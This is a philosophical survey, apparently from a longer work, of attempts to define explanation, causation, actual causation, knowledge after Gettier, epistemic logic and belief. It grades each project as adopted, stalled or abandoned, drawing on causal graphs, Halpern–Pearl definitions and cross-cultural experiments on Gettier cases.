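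But probabilities don't fix the direction of causation. If low barometer readings lowered the air pressure, and this brought storms, we could find the same statistics. In 1984 Salmon therefore turned to the physical processes that connect causes with effects. He distinguished causal processes by their ability to carry a mark. A car that scrapes a wall keeps the scratch, but a shadow distorted by a wall loses the distortion once it moves past. This gives a better account of physical causes but brings back the problem of relevance, because the pills do enter Jones's bloodstream and act on his body. The account also has trouble with a plant that died because nobody watered it, since no physical process connects the failure to water the plant with its death.

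The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued in the 1980s that science explains by unifying, which means deriving as many facts as possible from as few patterns of argument as possible. We don't need a separate pattern to explain why men who take birth control pills don't get pregnant if we already have one that covers all men. Similarly, we can explain the size of any object by how it was made or grew, while a pattern that derives size from shadows would not cover objects in the dark. But Eric Barnes objected in 1992 that Newton's laws work equally well backwards in time. We can deduce an eclipse from the positions of the Earth, Sun and Moon a month before it or a month after it. Both deductions use the same laws in the same way, but only the earlier positions explain the eclipse.

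The interventionist account, which James Woodward developed most fully in *Making Things Happen* (2003), starts from control. As Beckers (2025), in *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models*, summarizes the idea, *X* causes *Y* if, in some situation, changing *X* by an intervention can change *Y*. The intervention must not affect *Y* by any other route. This handles all four counterexamples:

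- If we shorten the flagpole, the shadow shrinks, but if we change the shadow with a lamp, the pole stays the same height.
- Pushing down a barometer's needle doesn't bring a storm.
- If Jones stops taking the pills, he still won't become pregnant.
- Curing the syphilis prevents the paresis.

Woodward's account defines causation in terms of intervention, which is itself a causal notion, so it would not satisfy someone who wanted a non-circular definition. Some explanations also don't seem causal at all. In an example from the philosopher Marc Lange, a mother fails to share 23 strawberries equally among three children because 23 is not divisible by three, and no intervention could change that.

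Hempel's account was very influential for a time. Salmon reports that the New Archaeology, a movement of the 1960s and 1970s, treated deductive-nomological explanation as a hallmark of real science. Few philosophers still accept it as a general account. Causal accounts are probably now the most popular, but unification and non-causal explanation still have defenders. No definition is standard, so the outcome for explanation is "stalled".

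### Causal graphs

During the same decades, other researchers formalized a different causal question, which was how to work out from data what would happen if someone intervened. Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines published *Causation, Prediction, and Search* in 1993, and the computer scientist Judea Pearl published *Causality* in 2000. They represented causes with a graph in which an arrow runs from each variable to those it directly affects, and no path of arrows leads back to its start. The causal Markov condition links this graph to probability. It states that once we know a variable's direct causes, we can learn more about it only from the variables it affects, directly or indirectly.

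For the barometer, one arrow runs from air pressure to the reading and another from air pressure to storms. The probability of any combination of pressure *p*, reading *r* and weather *w* is then

P(*p*) × P(*r* given *p*) × P(*w* given *p*).

Suppose that pressure is low on 20% of days, that the barometer always reads it correctly, and that a storm comes on 80% of low-pressure days and 10% of others. If we *see* a low reading, the chance of a storm is 80%. If we *make* the reading low by pushing the needle, we remove the arrow from pressure to the reading and drop the middle factor from the formula. The chance of a storm is then (0.2 × 0.8) + (0.8 × 0.1) = 24%, the average over all days. Pearl used the operator "do" to distinguish the probability of a storm after an intervention like this from its probability after an observation.

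Researchers can sometimes work backwards from data to the graph. Rain and a sprinkler may be unrelated in general, but if the lawn is wet and it hasn't rained, the sprinkler was probably on. This pattern shows that the arrows point towards the wet lawn, provided there are no hidden causes and no causal influences happen to cancel out. In other cases, including the barometer, several graphs fit the same statistics, and researchers need an experiment or outside knowledge to choose among them.

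This work shows exactly which conclusions follow from causal claims and data, which Hempel's account never did. It doesn't reduce causation to anything simpler, because each arrow in a causal graph is already a causal claim. Epidemiologists use the graphs to decide which variables to control for, and AI alignment researchers later cited Pearl's work as a success and built definitions of agents on it. Many statisticians and economists prefer a different notation, which compares each person's outcomes with and without a treatment, but they can translate most problems between the two. The grade for causal graphs is "adopted".

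### Actual causation

"Smoking causes cancer" is a general claim, while "David's smoking caused his cancer" is about one event. Philosophers call the relation in the second claim actual causation. Rosenberg and Glymour explain in their review of *Actual Causality* that a theory of actual causation should help people decide which events caused which others in technology, law and everyday life, even when they already know almost everything else about the situation.

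Lawyers often use the but-for test, asking whether the effect would have happened without the supposed cause. The test fails when there is a backup cause. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and shatters it. Her throw caused the bottle to shatter, but it fails the test because Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle anyway.

Pearl and the computer scientist Joseph Halpern proposed a definition in 2001 that uses equations to compute each variable from its direct causes. It lets us imagine different values for other variables before applying the but-for test. If Billy had not thrown, the bottle would have shattered only if Suzy threw, so her throw passes. To exclude Billy's throw, Halpern and Pearl also required the cause to be enough for the effect under the imagined change, even when we return any of the remaining variables to their actual values.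 If we imagine that Suzy doesn't throw but keep the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle, the bottle stays intact although Billy throws, so his throw fails.

Halpern (2015), *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, describes a counterexample to the 2001 definition that Mark Hopkins and Pearl found in 2003. A prisoner dies if *A* loads *B*'s gun and *B* shoots, or if *C* loads and fires his own gun. In fact, *A* loads *B*'s gun, *B* does not shoot, and *C* kills the prisoner. The 2001 definition lets us imagine that *B* shoots and *C* doesn't. The death then depends on whether *A* loads the gun, so the definition counts *A*'s loading as a cause of the death even though *B* never fired.

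In 2005 Halpern and Pearl added that the cause must still be enough for the effect when we make only some of the imagined changes. If neither *B* nor *C* shoots, the prisoner lives, so *A*'s action no longer counts as a cause. Critics soon found further counterexamples. In one, an assassin decides not to poison a man's coffee, but a bodyguard adds an antidote anyway. Under the 2005 definition, the antidote is a cause of the man's survival, because we can imagine that the assassin had used the poison.

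One response was to take account of what is normal, because this often influences people's judgements about causes, as *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) points out. Halpern's 2015 revision was simpler. It lets us hold any other variables fixed while we apply the but-for test, but only at their actual values. If we hold fixed that Billy's rock didn't hit, the bottle would have survived without Suzy's throw. Nothing we can hold fixed would make Billy's throw, *A*'s loading of the gun or the antidote matter by itself.

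The result still depends on which variables we include. Suppose that lightning and an arsonist's match both start a forest fire, and either would have been enough. Under the 2015 definition, neither is a cause alone, though together they are. Now add a variable for "the match was dropped and there was no lightning", and let the fire depend on this variable and the lightning. If we hold the new variable at its actual value, which is "no", the lightning alone becomes a cause and the match is not even part of one. If we instead add a variable for "there was lightning and no match was dropped", and let the fire depend on that variable and the match, the results are reversed. Halpern considers this a strength, because the choice of variables reflects what we care about. That is reasonable for an engineer who knows what she wants to find out, but it is less helpful to a court, where each side can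 propose its own model.

### Whether examples can settle the definition

In "Actual Causation: A Stone Soup Essay" (2010), Glymour and colleagues argued that this way of testing definitions can't work. Philosophers rely on their intuitions about cases with a few variables, but these are a tiny fraction of the possible cases, and larger cases produce new puzzles. For example, there are 2³² (about 4.3 billion) possible rules for turning five people's votes between two options into a result.

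In one of their cases, five people on a ranch vote under such a rule on whether to stay by the campfire or go on a round-up. If the first two agree, they decide. If the first disagrees with all the others, the first decides. Otherwise the majority wins. The first two vote for the round-up and the other three vote against it, so the group goes. According to Halpern, all five votes are causes of the round-up under his 2001 and 2005 definitions with Pearl, including the three against it. Under the 2015 definition, only the first vote is a cause. Halpern's intuition is that the first two votes were the causes, and he gets this result by adding variables for the parts of the rule.

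Glymour and colleagues concluded that collecting intuitions would not lead to a correct account, though they did not rule one out. Halpern concedes that he knows of no convincing way to show that a definition is right, and thinks the best anyone can do is show that it is useful.

Beckers tries to avoid the problem by asking what people need the concept for. He answers that it helps them learn and communicate causal models when they aren't sure the details are right. Under his definition, one event is an actual cause of another if the second depends on the first in some suitably simplified version of the model. For Suzy and Billy, we simplify the model by removing the arrow from Billy's hit to the bottle. The bottle then *might* have survived without Suzy's throw, so her throw is a cause. This is a better kind of argument, because one can dispute the purpose without first agreeing on cases.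 But it does not yet show that the definition serves that purpose better than its rivals.

Halpern and Pass extend the 2015 definition beyond equations to cover claims about beliefs as well. Roughly, *A* caused *B* if both are true and there is some true statement *C* such that, if *C* had held without *A*, *B* would have been false. They state this relative to a language, which limits what *C* can be. Without this limit, *C* could be "*A* or not *B*", and every true statement would meet the condition for every other. Much the same trick defeated Ayer's first criterion of meaning.

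Other researchers have used the existing definitions. *Causality and Decision-making* (2025) applies the Halpern–Pearl approach to models of computer security, and *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) builds on the 2015 version. But *On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains* (2026) develops a rival approach for systems that change continuously. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) compared twelve definitions, including one equivalent to Halpern's 2015 version, and recommended a different one.

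The better grade for actual causation is "stalled", though these applications are a reason to choose "adopted for a narrower use". Researchers still disagree about which definition to use, and *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) describes the cycle of proposals and counterexamples as continuing. The work has stalled even though the definitions use the same causal models that succeeded so well for general claims.

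## Knowledge after Gettier, from 1963

Philosophers went through the same cycle of definitions and counterexamples with knowledge, decades before they did so with actual causation. They wanted to say what it takes to know that something is so, for example that a shop is open. (Knowing a person, or knowing how to ride a bicycle, is a different matter.)

A true belief isn't enough, because people sometimes guess correctly. Suppose William flips a coin and is certain, for no reason at all, that it will land tails. If it does, his belief was true, but he didn't know. The obvious remedy is to require good grounds. On the resulting definition, a person *S* knows that *p* if and only if:

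1. *p* is true;
2. *S* believes that *p*; and
3. *S* is justified in believing that *p*.

The third condition doesn't require *S* to have defended the belief. Most people would struggle to prove that five plus five is ten, but they are still justified in believing it.

Philosophers often call this the traditional definition, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) calls that story "a bit of a convenient fiction", because the people who attacked the definition did the most to spell it out. *Justified True Belief* (Verhaegh 2025) traces the search for such conditions to British discussions in the 1940s and 1950s. Ayer's 1956 version was that to know something is to be sure of it, to be right, and to have the right to be sure.

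### Gettier's counterexample

In the three-page paper *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, Gettier (1963) argued that justified true belief is not sufficient for knowledge. He assumed that people can be justified in believing something false, and that if they are justified in a belief, they are also justified in believing whatever they deduce from it.

Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The president of the company has told Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted the coins in Jones's pocket and found ten. Smith deduces that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact, Smith will get the job, and he happens to have ten coins in his own pocket, though he has never counted them. His belief is true and he has good grounds for it, but it isn't knowledge, because he based it on the coins in Jones's pocket.

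Others had noticed such cases long before Gettier. Around 770 the Indian philosopher Dharmottara described thirsty travellers who see a mirage, walk to the spot and find real water under a rock. Bertrand Russell described someone who reads the correct time from a stopped clock. These cases attracted much less attention than Gettier's paper, which led many philosophers to look for a fourth condition or a replacement for the third.

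### Repairs

Michael Clark published a repair the same year. In its simplest form, it adds the condition that the belief must not be inferred from anything false. Smith's belief fails this condition because he inferred it from the falsehood that Jones would get the job. But some cases seem to involve no inference. James sees what looks like a dog in a field and believes there is a dog there. He is looking at a perfect robot dog, while a real dog lies out of sight a few feet away. One could reply that James tacitly assumes the thing he sees is a dog. We would then need a rule for which tacit assumptions count, since most people take some false things for granted.

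In 1967 Alvin Goldman proposed that, for a belief to be empirical knowledge, the fact itself must cause it. He left out other kinds of knowledge, such as mathematics, because numbers don't cause anything. The hidden dog didn't affect James's belief, and the coins in Smith's pocket didn't affect Smith's, so neither of them knows. The best-known counterexample came from Carl Ginet, and Goldman himself published it in 1976. Henry drives through a county full of barn facades that look exactly like barns from the road. He happens to look at the only real barn and believes it is a barn. The barn caused his belief in the normal way, but the belief seems too lucky to be knowledge.

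Keith Lehrer and Thomas Paxson suggested in 1969 that knowledge is *undefeated* justified true belief. Roughly, a defeater is a truth that would destroy the person's justification if he learned it. "Jones will not get the job" is a defeater for Smith. This rule is too strict, because some truths are misleading. In Lehrer and Paxson's example, a man sees Tom Grabit steal a library book. Unknown to him, Tom's mother has said that Tom was far away and that his twin brother was in the library, but she is a compulsive liar and the twin doesn't exist. Hearing only that she had said this would destroy the witness's justification, but he surely knows who took the book. Lehrer and Paxson therefore counted a truth as a defeater only if the person is justified in believing it to be false. The witness has no opinion about what Tom's mother said, so the fact that she said it is not a defeater.

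A small change to the story brings the problem back. Suppose the witness has read in a normally reliable newspaper that Tom's mother died last year. He now has good reason to think she has said nothing about the theft. Her statement therefore counts as a defeater, and he no longer knows that Tom was the thief, even though he saw the theft just as clearly as before.

Reliabilists require a belief to come from a process that mostly produces true beliefs. This rules out William's guess. The American philosopher Fred Dretske also thought it made better sense of knowledge in animals, which don't seem to justify their beliefs. But Henry's eyesight is very reliable, so he would know that he sees a barn. A reliabilist could answer that the relevant process is looking at barns from the road *in this county*, which is usually misleading. But if we can describe the process as narrowly as we like, we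 can get almost any verdict we want.

### Knowledge and what might have happened

In *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), Robert Nozick proposed that knowledge tracks the truth. The main condition is that if *p* were false, *S* would not believe it. The travellers in the desert fail this test because they would have seen the mirage and believed there was water even if there had been none.

The American philosopher Saul Kripke showed that the condition gives odd results when the barns have colours. Suppose that all the facades are green and the real barn in front of Henry is red. If that red barn were not there, he would see a green facade or nothing, so he would not believe that he saw a red barn, and his belief that he sees one therefore tracks the truth. But if there were no barn at all, he might see a green facade and believe that it was a barn, so his belief that he sees a barn does not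 track the truth. Henry would therefore know that there is a red barn without knowing that there is a barn.

Keith DeRose pointed out a similar problem in 1995. On Nozick's condition, George knows that he has hands, because he would have noticed if he had lost them. But he doesn't know that he isn't the handless victim of a demon who feeds him illusions, because if he were, he would still believe that he wasn't. DeRose called such combinations abominable, and most philosophers now reject the condition.

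Ernest Sosa reversed it in 1999. A belief is *safe* if it is true in every nearby situation in which the person holds it. If no demons exist in George's world, situations with demons are remote, so his belief that he isn't a demon's victim is safe. In Juan Comesaña's counterexample, Judy directs guests to a Halloween party. The host wants to keep Michael away, so if Judy sees him, the party will move. A guest who nearly wore a convincing Michael costume, but decided against it, gets correct directions and seems to know where the party is. Yet he could easily have worn the costume, received the same directions and been wrong.

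A defender of safety can say that the situation with the costume isn't near enough to count, but then we need to know what "near" means. Williamson, who thinks that knowledge requires safety, concedes that we may have to decide whether someone knows before we can decide whether the belief is safe. In that case safety can't be part of a definition. The condition also doesn't exclude lucky guesses in mathematics, because a theorem is true in every situation.

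Sosa's later account compares a believer to an archer. One gust of wind might blow a skilful shot off course and another might blow it back, so that it hits the target, but not *because of* the archer's skill. Sosa identified knowledge with a belief that is true because of the believer's intellectual skill. Smith reasons well, but his belief is true because of the coins in his own pocket. The account works less well for Henry, who seems to recognize the barn by his ordinary skill at recognizing barns. Some defenders say that he lacks this skill in a county full of facades. Sosa accepted that Henry knows, but said he lacks a higher kind of knowledge.

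### Zagzebski's recipe

By the 1990s some philosophers suspected that these failures had a common cause. Zagzebski (1994), in *The Inescapability of Gettier Problems*, gave a procedure for producing counterexamples:

1. Take a belief that meets every condition in the definition except truth, and that is false through bad luck.
2. Keep everything that supports the belief the same, but change something else so that the belief is true through good luck.

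Her main target was Alvin Plantinga, who required that a person's faculties work properly in a suitable environment. In her example, Mary can usually recognize her husband in his chair from fifteen feet away in dim light. One evening she looks into the living room and mistakes his brother for him. Her eyes are working normally and nobody is trying to fool her, so her belief that her husband is in the living room meets Plantinga's conditions but is false. If her husband is also in the room, sitting on the other side where she can't see him, her belief is true and still meets the conditions, but it isn't knowledge.

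The recipe also works against weaker versions of the no-defeaters condition, which are limited to evidence the person might reasonably come across. A doctor diagnoses virus X because her patient has all the symptoms and a very high level of antibodies. In fact an unknown virus is causing the symptoms, and the antibodies remain from an old infection. No evidence she could reasonably find counts significantly against her diagnosis. If the patient also caught virus X this morning, too recently for it to have any effect, the diagnosis is true, but only by accident.

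Each case this argument produces counts against a definition only if we agree that the person doesn't know, so it isn't a triviality proof. It also needs a *false* belief that meets every condition except truth. Reliability and the absence of false premises allow such a belief, but several other repairs rule it out. A false belief can't be caused by the corresponding fact, because there is no such fact, and it can't be safe, track the truth, or be true because of skill. Lehrer and Paxson's condition also rules it out, because when *p* is false, "*p* is false" is itself a defeater. These accounts have their own counterexamples, but this general argument doesn't apply to them.

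Zagzebski described three ways out. We could say that nobody is ever justified in believing something false, which makes the truth condition redundant. Mary would then have been justified on all the other evenings but not on this one, although she looked just as carefully. We could instead make the link between justification and truth so loose that luck no longer matters, and accept that Gettier's Smith knows. Or we could mention luck in the definition. Peter Unger had suggested something similar in 1968, when he required that a belief not be true by accident. But someone lucky enough to win an encyclopedia in a raffle can still learn a great deal from it, so the definition would have to specify which kind of luck prevents knowledge without being circular.

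### Rejecting the analysis or the counterexamples

In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), Williamson argued that the search for a definition was a mistake. On his view, knowledge is more basic than belief and justification, so philosophers should use it to explain other concepts instead of defining it in terms of them. For example, he identified a person's evidence with what that person knows. He also described knowledge as the most general mental state that guarantees truth. If you see or remember that it rained, then it did rain, and you know that it did.

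The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds no simple argument for Williamson's view; the case for it depends on how much the view helps to explain. The view fits the history well, but a basic concept can still be vague, and treating knowledge as basic doesn't settle Henry's case.

Edward Craig suggested in 1990 that we start from what people need the concept of knowledge for. He thought they use it to identify reliable informants, and he accepted some counterexamples to his account for the sake of this explanation. His approach is close to explication, as is Olsson's proposal in section 1.

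Weatherson (2003), in *What Good are Counterexamples?*, asked why philosophers had given up a simple definition so readily. In ethics, a theory can survive some very unwelcome verdicts about cases, while one such verdict was usually enough to end a theory of knowledge. People can also be wrong about the boundaries of their own concepts, as they were when they counted whales as fish. Weatherson proposed judging a theory by four tests:

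- It should conflict with few intuitions about cases, and preferably explain the ones it rejects.
- It should not have unacceptable general consequences.
- It should pick out something theoretically important, in terms that are themselves important.
- It should be simple.

Justified true belief does badly on the first test, but Weatherson thought it might do well enough on the other three to be correct. He considered it possible, though perhaps not likely, that "knows" already means having a justified true belief, even though Gettier's cases seem to show otherwise. This was a claim about the ordinary concept, not a proposal to replace it like Carnap's.

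The general point is right and applies to many of the counterexamples in earlier sections, but it is less convincing as a defence of this definition. Zoologists gained a lot when they stopped counting whales as fish, and nobody has shown a similar benefit from counting Smith's belief as knowledge. Gettier's distinction also seems useful. When Smith hears that he has the job, he will lose his reason for thinking that the successful candidate has ten coins, whereas knowledge usually survives the discovery of further facts. In *Is Knowledge Justified True Belief?*, John Turri considers Weatherson's defence and also concludes that knowledge is more than justified true belief.

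### Experiments on Gettier cases

All these arguments assumed that other people would judge the cases as philosophers did. In 2001 Jonathan Weinberg, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich tested this on American university students. In their story, Bob's friend Jill has owned a Buick for years, so Bob believes that she drives an American car. Thieves have recently stolen the Buick, and Jill has replaced it with a Pontiac, which is also American. Most students with Western backgrounds said that Bob only believes that Jill drives an American car and does not know it. Only 43% of the East Asian students and 39% of the South Asian students agreed. If this difference were real, philosophers might have spent decades analysing a concept of knowledge specific to their own culture.

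The study included only 23 people from each of the two Asian groups. Three later projects, one by Jennifer Nagel, one by Minsun Kim and Yuan Yuan, and one by Hamid Seyedsayamdost, looked for such differences and did not find them. In *Gettier Across Cultures* (2015), Machery, Stich and colleagues questioned 521 people in the United States, Brazil, India and Japan in their own languages. They analysed the answers of the 245 who considered the characters' beliefs justified. When the choice was between "knows" and "feels like she knows but doesn't actually know", 65% to 95% of participants in each country chose the second for the Gettier cases.

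In 2017 the group published a much larger study, *The Gettier Intuition from South America to Asia*, with a final sample of 2,230 people at 24 sites, in 17 languages. Participants read about Paul, whose wife Mary hasn't come home. He calls a hospital and learns that it has admitted a Mary Jones, so he believes that his wife is in hospital. The patient is another Mary Jones, but his wife has had a heart attack and is in a different hospital. At 23 of the 24 sites, roughly 70% to 90% of participants said that Paul thought he knew his wife was in hospital but didn't actually know it. The exception was a group of 21 Bedouins in Israel, which is too small to show much.

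This is strong evidence against large cultural differences in this case, but the wording of the question mattered. When the researchers asked only whether Paul knew, most participants in France, Italy, Lebanon and Iran said yes. Machery and colleagues explain that people sometimes use "know" to mean "feel certain", and they added the second question to exclude that sense. Their explanation is plausible, but the phrase "did not actually know" may also have suggested an answer.

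Participants who scored higher on a short test of reflective thinking, whose questions have tempting wrong answers, were more likely to deny that Paul knew. The odds of denying it were two to three times as high for those with a perfect score as for those who got every question wrong.

Judgements also vary from one Gettier case to another. Christina Starmans and Ori Friedman reported in 2012 that most people attribute knowledge in some of them. In one story, a burglar takes a man's watch and leaves a cheap plastic one in its place, and the man still believes that there is a watch on the table. Starmans and Friedman suggested that people are more willing to attribute knowledge when the evidence was authentic, as when the man put down his own watch, than when it only appeared to be informative. Gonnerman, Singh and Toomey tested this effect in three experiments in *Authentic and Apparent Evidence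 Gettier Cases Across American and Indian Nationalities* and found some support for it, though some results differed between the two countries.

In the largest of these studies, Hall, Schmidt and colleagues (2024, *Registered Replication Report*) gave three stories to 4,724 people in 19 regions. Participants were 1.86 times more likely to attribute knowledge in an ordinary case of justified true belief than in a Gettier case. The effect was smallest for a story about Darrel, who correctly identifies an animal surrounded by members of an almost identical species. An earlier experiment with this story had found no significant difference.

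Darrel's situation closely resembles Henry's in the barn case. That case was a main reason for rejecting the causal and reliabilist accounts, and it is also the hardest case for Sosa's. Those rejections therefore look less secure than the rejection of justified true belief. But the results don't rescue reliabilism, because Mary's eyesight is reliable too.

### Where the analysis stands

Philosophers also disagree about which kinds of facts determine whether someone knows something. In Jason Stanley's 2005 example, Hannah remembers that her bank was open on a Saturday two weeks ago. If nothing depends on it, it seems right for her to say she knows the bank will be open this Saturday. If she must pay in a cheque before a bill is due, it seems right for her to say she doesn't know, although her evidence is the same. Stanley concluded that knowledge depends partly on the stakes. Others hold that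 the standard for "know" is higher in some conversations, as it is for "tall", or that Hannah is just being cautious. A cross-cultural study led by David Rose in 2017 found that people's judgements about such cases did not depend on the stakes.

PhilPapers' *Survey questions* for 2020 offered philosophers three positions on the analysis of knowledge: justified true belief, some other analysis, or no analysis. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no analysis is widely accepted. Sosa's and several others still have defenders, though, so the analysis of knowledge is "stalled".

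### Epistemic logic

A year before Gettier's paper, the Finnish logician Jaakko Hintikka published *Knowledge and Belief* (1962), which started a more successful line of work. He asked what follows from statements about what people know, rather than what turns a belief into knowledge. In his account, a person knows that *p* if *p* is true in every possible situation compatible with what the person knows.

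Suppose a card lies face down and is either red or black. Ann has looked at it and Bob hasn't, but he saw her look. If the card is red, only the red situation is compatible with what Ann knows, so she knows that it is red. Both situations are compatible with what Bob knows, so he doesn't know the colour. But in both situations Ann knows the colour, so Bob knows that she does. The method gives exact results about what people know about one another's knowledge, a subject that quickly becomes confusing in ordinary language.

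If *Kp* means that a certain person knows that *p*, the usual axioms are:

- Distribution: if *Kp* and *K*(if *p* then *q*), then *Kq*.
- Truth: if *Kp*, then *p*.
- Positive introspection: if *Kp*, then *KKp*.
- Negative introspection: if not *Kp*, then *K*(not *Kp*).

There is also a rule that the person knows every logical truth. Each of the last three axioms corresponds to a property of compatibility between situations. For example, the truth axiom holds if every situation is compatible with what the person knows in it. Hintikka accepted the first three axioms but rejected negative introspection, which fails for Smith in Gettier's example. Smith doesn't know that Jones will get the job, since it is false, but he thinks he knows it, so he doesn't know that he doesn't know it.

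The logic has an unrealistic consequence, which philosophers call logical omniscience. If *q* follows from *p*, then *q* is true in every situation in which *p* is true, so anyone who knows that *p* also knows that *q*, however long the proof. Someone who knew the rules of chess would know whether White can always force a win. Hintikka answered that the logic describes what people could work out from what they already know if they followed the consequences far enough. Later logicians tried to remove omniscience, for example by requiring that a person be aware of a statement to know it, but none of these systems has replaced the standard one.

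Omniscience causes few problems in some applications. In 1976 the economist Robert Aumann used an equivalent model, in which all four axioms hold, to define common knowledge. Two people have common knowledge of something if both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. Aumann proved that if two people start with the same probabilities and later have common knowledge of each other's current probability for some event, those probabilities must be equal, even if the people have seen different evidence. Economists have used similar models to study why people with different information trade.

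In the 1980s Joseph Halpern, whose work on causation appears in section 5, and Yoram Moses applied the logic to networks of computers. A processor "knows" a fact if the fact holds in every state of the network that is compatible with the processor's data. Halpern and Moses used this definition to analyse an old puzzle about two generals who will win only if they attack together, and who communicate by messengers whom the enemy may capture. The first general sends a time for the attack but can't be sure that the message arrived. The second sends a confirmation but can't be sure that it arrived either. Each message that gets through adds one more level of knowledge about the other's knowledge, but a guaranteed joint attack requires common knowledge, which no finite number of such messages can produce. The same limit applies to computers that have to act together over an unreliable connection.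 Omniscience causes no trouble here, because the engineer uses the logic to work out what information is available to the processor, and the processor doesn't have to draw any conclusions.

Hintikka's definition can't settle Gettier's question, because it already uses "knows" to say which situations are compatible with a person's knowledge. He also wanted his logic to illuminate the everyday notion of knowledge, but it implies that people know every logical consequence of what they know, which is far from true of actual people. The logic is standard in theoretical economics and the theory of distributed computing as an account of the information available to someone. Epistemic logic therefore counts as "adopted for a narrower use".

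## Belief and mental content, from 1947

Every definition of knowledge in the previous section used the concept of belief without defining it. Belief is hard to define too, as are desire, fear, hope and other states directed at something. Philosophers call this directedness intentionality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* (2003) describes it as the power of minds to be about things, and credits the philosopher Franz Brentano with reviving the medieval term. In this sense, "intentional" has no special connection with doing something on purpose.

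Intentional concepts differ in two ways from most of the concepts that scientists have made exact. First, the object of an intentional state need not exist. A child can want a unicorn, though nobody can ride one. Second, replacing a name with another name for the same thing can make a true sentence false. Mark Twain and Samuel Clemens were the same man, so if Twain was born in Missouri, Clemens was too. Yet Maria may believe that Twain wrote *Huckleberry Finn* without believing that Clemens did. Mathematicians and physicists constantly replace equals with equals, so a formal account of belief has to explain why this fails for belief and which replacements are still valid.

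### Belief reports

Carnap, in *Meaning and Necessity*, said that two expressions have the same extension if they apply to the same things, and the same intension if the rules of the language alone guarantee this. We can swap expressions with the same intension, such as "8" and "5 + 3", after "necessarily" without changing whether the sentence is true, but we can't always do so after "believes that". All the theorems of arithmetic have the same intension, because they are true in every state-description, but people believe some and doubt others.

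Carnap therefore also compared how sentences are built. Two sentences are intensionally isomorphic if they are built the same way and each part has the same intension as its counterpart. "2 + 5 is greater than 3" is isomorphic to "II + V is greater than III", but not to "7 is greater than 3", which contains no addition. On his account, John believes that 2 + 5 is greater than 3 if he is disposed to affirm a sentence in some language that is isomorphic to "2 + 5 is greater than 3".

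Church's *Intensional Isomorphism and Identity of Belief* (1954) showed that this test is too loose. The example uses two new words for positive whole numbers. A number *n* is *P* if it is less than 3, and *Q* if there are positive whole numbers *x*, *y* and *z* such that *xⁿ* + *yⁿ* = *zⁿ*. Fermat's last theorem implies that only 1 and 2 are *Q*, so the two words have the same intension. "Some number is *Q* but not *P*" is therefore isomorphic to "Some number is *P* but not *P*". The second sentence is a plain contradiction, but a competent mathematician could have believed the first, since nobody proved Fermat's theorem until the 1990s.

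Church's repair required matching words to be synonyms and let a word match a longer phrase with the same meaning. This handles the example, but it makes the account depend on synonymy, and Quine had recently argued that nobody could explain synonymy.

In 1950 the American logician Benson Mates had published an argument that threatens even the repaired version. Rattan and Durand (2022), in *Mates and the hierarchy*, explain it with an example of Putnam's, which assumes that "Greeks" and "Hellenes" are synonyms:

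- No one doubts that anyone who thinks all Greeks are Greeks thinks all Greeks are Greeks.
- No one doubts that anyone who thinks all Greeks are Greeks thinks all Greeks are Hellenes.

The first sentence seems true. The second is false if even one person has the doubt, and some philosophers who study belief reports apparently do. Yet the sentences differ only by a synonym. The same argument works for any other pair of synonyms, so it seems that either no two words are synonyms or we can't always swap synonyms in a belief report without changing whether the report is true.

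Church replied with the example of "fortnight". German has no single word for it, so a translator would use the same German words for "fortnight" and "period of fourteen days". Mates's two sentences, built with these expressions, would then have the same German translation, so one couldn't be true and the other false. Church concluded that Mates had misunderstood his own doubt, and that it was about English words. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Alonzo Church* points out that Church never explained how someone who understands both expressions could have even that doubt.

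Church came to think there was more than one useful criterion for when two sentences express the same belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three that he developed, each with a problem. The loosest requires only logical equivalence, so anyone who believes one mathematical theorem believes them all. A stricter one lets us replace a calculation with its result, but someone might believe that 91 is prime without believing that 7 × 13 is prime. The strictest relies on synonyms, and it counts different ways of writing Fermat's theorem as different beliefs even when they give a mathematician the same information.

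According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, Carnap's work on intensions had a decisive influence on theoretical linguistics and was important for the logic of necessity. Formal treatments of belief reports have been less successful. Rattan and Durand propose that "Greeks" and "Hellenes" can share a meaning while people think about that meaning in two different ways. This difference matters only when one belief report contains another. Other philosophers reject solutions of this kind, and no account is standard, so this work has "stalled".

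### Tests for the mental

The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm tried to turn Brentano's idea into tests that anyone could apply to a sentence. In *Perceiving* (1957) he proposed three, and a simple sentence counts as intentional if it passes any of them:

1. It contains a name or description, and neither the sentence nor its denial implies that the thing exists or that it doesn't. An example is "Diogenes is looking for an honest man".
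2. It contains a clause, and neither the sentence nor its denial implies that the clause is true or that it's false. An example is "James believes that there are tigers in India".
3. Replacing a name with another name or description of the same thing can make the sentence false.

Chisholm claimed that we need such sentences only to describe minds. However, "It is likely that it will rain" passes the second test. "Necessarily, 8 is greater than 7" passes the third, because there are eight planets but "Necessarily, the number of planets is greater than 7" is false.

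In the 1960s he tried a test for whether the words that introduce a clause describe something mental. They pass if logic alone never settles whether the resulting sentence is true, whatever the clause. "Maria believes that" passes, even when followed by "2 + 2 = 4". "Necessarily" and "it is likely that" fail, as they should, but "it is written on the wall that" passes. One could answer that writing means something only because people use it to express their thoughts. That is a good point, but it relies on knowing which meanings come from minds, which the test was supposed to establish. Hardly anyone still looks for a purely logical mark of the mental, so the outcome is "abandoned".

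Quine agreed with Chisholm that we can't define intentional concepts in non-intentional terms, but in *Word and Object* (1960) he argued that this showed the concepts to be baseless. He was happy to use them in everyday life, but he held that a strict scientific description of the world would mention only the physical constitution and behaviour of organisms. This seems too strong. Biologists can't define "predator" in the vocabulary of physics either, but they have discovered many general truths about predators, and the same could be true of belief.

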